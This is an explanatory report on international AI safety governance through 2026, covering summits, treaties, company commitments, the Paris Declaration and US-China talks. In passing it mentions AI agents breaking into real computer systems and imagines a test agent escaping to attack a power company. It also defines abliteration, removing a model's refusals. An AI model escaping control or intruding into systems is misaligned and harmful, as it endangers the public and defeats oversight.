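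France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes a shift from safety towards getting people to use AI. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, has six priorities. Only one mentions safety, in a list that also includes openness, transparency and ethics. The statement does not include the thresholds promised in Seoul.

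Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris AI summit declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States refused because it opposed heavy regulation, while Britain seems to have wanted more from the text. DW's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that a British government spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out harder questions about national security. A stronger statement might have won over Britain, but it would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

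At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration. It relied on voluntary cooperation, and critics thought it was too general to protect anyone. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the American government can't have thought the declaration committed it to much.

Earlier that month, governments had met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss AI in warfare. Only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed principles on keeping humans accountable for AI weapons, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. These principles were not binding either, but some governments still feared falling behind rivals with fewer constraints. Bad relations between Washington and its European allies also discouraged countries from signing.

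### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what it would do about them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the threshold the company had set.

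By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, but was not among the twelve.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the commitment to check, but it doesn't prove that a company follows the framework. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report, which it published weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments. The two sides had no way to settle the dispute because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model and no one had the authority to interpret them.

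The commitments probably still helped. Several of the companies had no public framework before the Seoul summit, and journalists and staff can hold a company to thresholds it has written down. But each company wrote its own rules and can change them whenever it likes. A treaty could fix both weaknesses fairly easily by setting a reporting deadline and naming someone to hear complaints.

### Treaties and the United Nations

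The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people should be able to challenge decisions that a government makes about them using AI. Each party may either apply the treaty's rules directly to companies or regulate them in some other way. National security is exempt from the treaty.

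The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. That is a small number, but the treaty still had too few ratifications a year after it opened for signature. Joe Biden's administration signed it, but signing alone doesn't make the United States a party. Even if every signatory ratified it, the treaty would do little about the risks that worry Hassabis, because it doesn't limit training or require anyone to test frontier models for dangerous skills.

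The broadest forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a scientific panel on AI. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Any UN member can attend, including the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven earlier initiatives. Governments exchange views there but do not negotiate binding rules.

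The UN Security Council can create obligations for every UN member without their individual consent. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle impose AI rules in the same way, for instance by requiring every government to report serious incidents. This would be much quicker than waiting for 190 countries to ratify a treaty.

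On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Yoshua Bengio was also due to speak. But the United States could veto any binding resolution. The day before the briefing, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

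### The Call for Control

Two days before that briefing, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement with 20 other leaders. It followed several cases in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The statement lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission.

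The Call asks more of companies than of governments. It recommends that companies accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also recommends that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

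The Call is not binding and does not define its thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders could do some of what they ask for without waiting for other countries. Australia, for example, could pass a law requiring tests for any frontier model sold there. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and funding for Bengio's research, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

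The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call, so it lacks the governments of nearly all the leading developers. But the signatories include the Netherlands, where the chip-making machine company ASML is based, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which host large data centres. If these governments wanted to help track the world's AI chips, their participation would matter much more than their number suggests.

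### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group promised more, in a text that commits companies as well as states. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The *Paris Declaration* lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

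According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, the Canadian government published a different list, which has only six of the nine states but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. The declaration is still open to new endorsements. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

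The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public collection. This would be useful even if no one else joined. If Japanese and British testers report their results in the same way, a government in Sierra Leone with no testers of its own can compare two models before a hospital buys one.

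Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. These mechanisms must also work during training and internal use, which many AI rules don't cover. But they apply only to operations a developer controls, which leaves out open-weight models running elsewhere. The signatories acknowledged this problem, and in particular "abliteration" (altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but didn't agree on what to do about it.

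Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluations "where appropriate" and consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already gives testers a week with its models could carry on as before. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he had no objection to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

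They are probably right about any promise that goes strongly against a company's interests. A company has its own reasons to build an off switch, but less reason to publish a bad test result a week before a big launch. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the best models, so the declaration covers much of frontier AI development through them even though their government did not join. Google's absence leaves a bigger gap than most countries' absence would.

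### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed a separate declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

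The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025 to make members less dependent on suppliers who could pressure them. The ten countries will protect ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI companies rely on, and work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA (2026). The declaration aims to keep AI technology secure and available to members, and doesn't call for testing models or slowing AI development.

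Pax Silica could still help a later safety agreement. Governments that cooperate against smuggling have to find out where the chips go, and an inspectorate would need the same information. But when asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said her government opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. It would be hard to persuade China to join a chip register that grew out of Pax Silica.

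### What Trump and Xi agreed

Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the China scholar Samm Sacks said a formal agreement on AI might be nearly impossible. She thought Xi and Donald Trump only had to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The two governments went slightly further, announcing a channel for handling AI-related incidents and saying they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The White House said the two sides would talk again in November.

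A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. If American officials warned them within an hour, with enough detail to confirm what had happened, they might shut the agent out and not retaliate. The channel would need officials on duty at both ends and some agreement on which incidents to report.

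The emergency channel that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed in September was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA, which cited Reuters. The two governments were still relying on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the talks in Shenzhen would cover ways for the two countries to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced models.

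Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached their unwritten understanding on human involvement in military AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi's reported remark is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

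Without a text, it is hard to know what the two presidents agreed to. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered "major" military actions. A missile defence system that an officer switches on in the morning and that fires by itself in the afternoon might break the first version but not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

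Biden and Xi had reached a clearer understanding earlier, when they met in Peru in November 2024. The White House published a statement that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered fewer decisions than Bessent's version, but a later president could cite its wording.

The Shenzhen understanding also resembles the principles that both governments refused to sign in A Coruña nine months earlier. The two governments may object less to the idea of human control than to signing a text with dozens of other countries, which could then accuse them of breaking it. They may also find a private promise easier to make because it would be easier to ignore later.

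Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to the news report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). These remarks were milder than his speech in Shenzhen, in which he opposed any attempt to control or stifle AI. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A thirty-day test would easily meet that condition, but a long pause in training almost certainly would not.

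### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants concern about AI in 2026 to lead to an agreement among the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. In September he said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of AISI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he hopes leaders will sign the agreement at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year.

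IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) sets out four safeguards that Burnham proposed to MPs on 30 November. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The first safeguard is vague. Most companies would accept it at once if it means that an operator can switch a model off, but it could slow the leading laboratories considerably if it means that humans must understand and approve each step when AI systems help build their successors.

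The G20 is a fairly good size for negotiating an AI compact. It includes the United States, China and most other countries with serious AI companies, but far fewer governments than a climate conference. However, the Netherlands takes part only through the EU, and Taiwan isn't a member, despite its importance to the chip supply. G20 leaders normally issue political statements instead of treaties, so the compact would probably be voluntary.

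G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, which would give Trump a veto. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. Burnham could do the same with rules on incident reports, which would be useful even if only 18 countries adopted them. An agreement without the United States would achieve much less if it tried to limit what developers can build.

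The next G20 summit is due in Miami in mid-December 2026. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that the American hosts had stripped the agenda of substance and saw the summit as a setting for Trump to meet Xi. That makes a wide agreement on AI unlikely at the summit, though the two presidents could use their fourth meeting of the year to get the incident channel working. AISI is expected to publish draft technical standards before the summit, so other governments may at least have something specific to discuss.

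### How fast negotiators and AI move

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when governments met at Bletchley, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. It grew more than 250-fold in the three years between GPT-4's release and that evaluation, doubling about every four and a half months or faster. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and success on software tasks is an imperfect measure of danger.

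Negotiators drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty between 2022 and 2024, starting before ChatGPT came out and finishing after GPT-4 did. Burnham's schedule leaves about 14 months between his September announcement and the Manchester summit. If the best model can do 16-hour tasks when the talks begin, and that length keeps doubling every four and a half months, the best model at the signing will do tasks of about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. If the length doubles only every seven months, the figure will be 64 hours.

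A list of dangerous capabilities could therefore be out of date by the time leaders sign it, but a duty to report incidents or allow independent testing would make sense however capable the models had become.

Governments can also move quickly when few of them are involved and they already want a deal. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in under two weeks in Moscow, after years of disagreement about inspections. The Paris Declaration came seven weeks after the Call for Control, although its members accepted no penalties. So slow procedure only partly explains the lack of stronger AI rules.

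### Broad agreements and small groups

Governments have agreed widely on AI when the agreement required almost nothing of them. Texts with more specific duties, such as the 2023 testing arrangement and the Paris Declaration, have had fewer backers. This fits the usual expectation that demanding agreements attract fewer countries, but a dozen or so texts are too few to establish it. Different American policy over just three presidential terms would be enough to produce a very different table. Biden's government joined the testing arrangement and signed the Council of Europe's treaty, while Trump's has refused almost everything except the New Delhi text, his supply-chain group and his talks with Xi. The election that replaced Biden with Trump may have affected the results more than the number of countries negotiating did.

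China signed the broad texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi and founded an organisation of its own, but it has stayed out of the small groups that test models. Some of those groups might not have wanted China as a member, since companies in their member countries would be reluctant to show a Chinese agency an unreleased model.

Limiting talks to a few parties hasn't guaranteed a detailed agreement either. The talks between Trump and Xi involve only two governments but have so far produced less detail than a declaration by nine states and nine companies. If the two governments kept their promises, these would matter far more than the declaration, because they cover the two countries that could undo everyone else's restraint.

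The record so far gives some support to starting with a small group on testing and incident reports, where a few governments and companies have already agreed on useful work. For a pause or a ban on dangerous models, it does not yet support either starting with a small group or seeking agreement from most countries. The most encouraging sign would be a working incident channel, because it would be the first AI safety measure that the American and Chinese governments had to operate together. It would also help if Google and a leading Chinese developer signed the Paris Declaration, particularly if they then published test results that embarrassed them.
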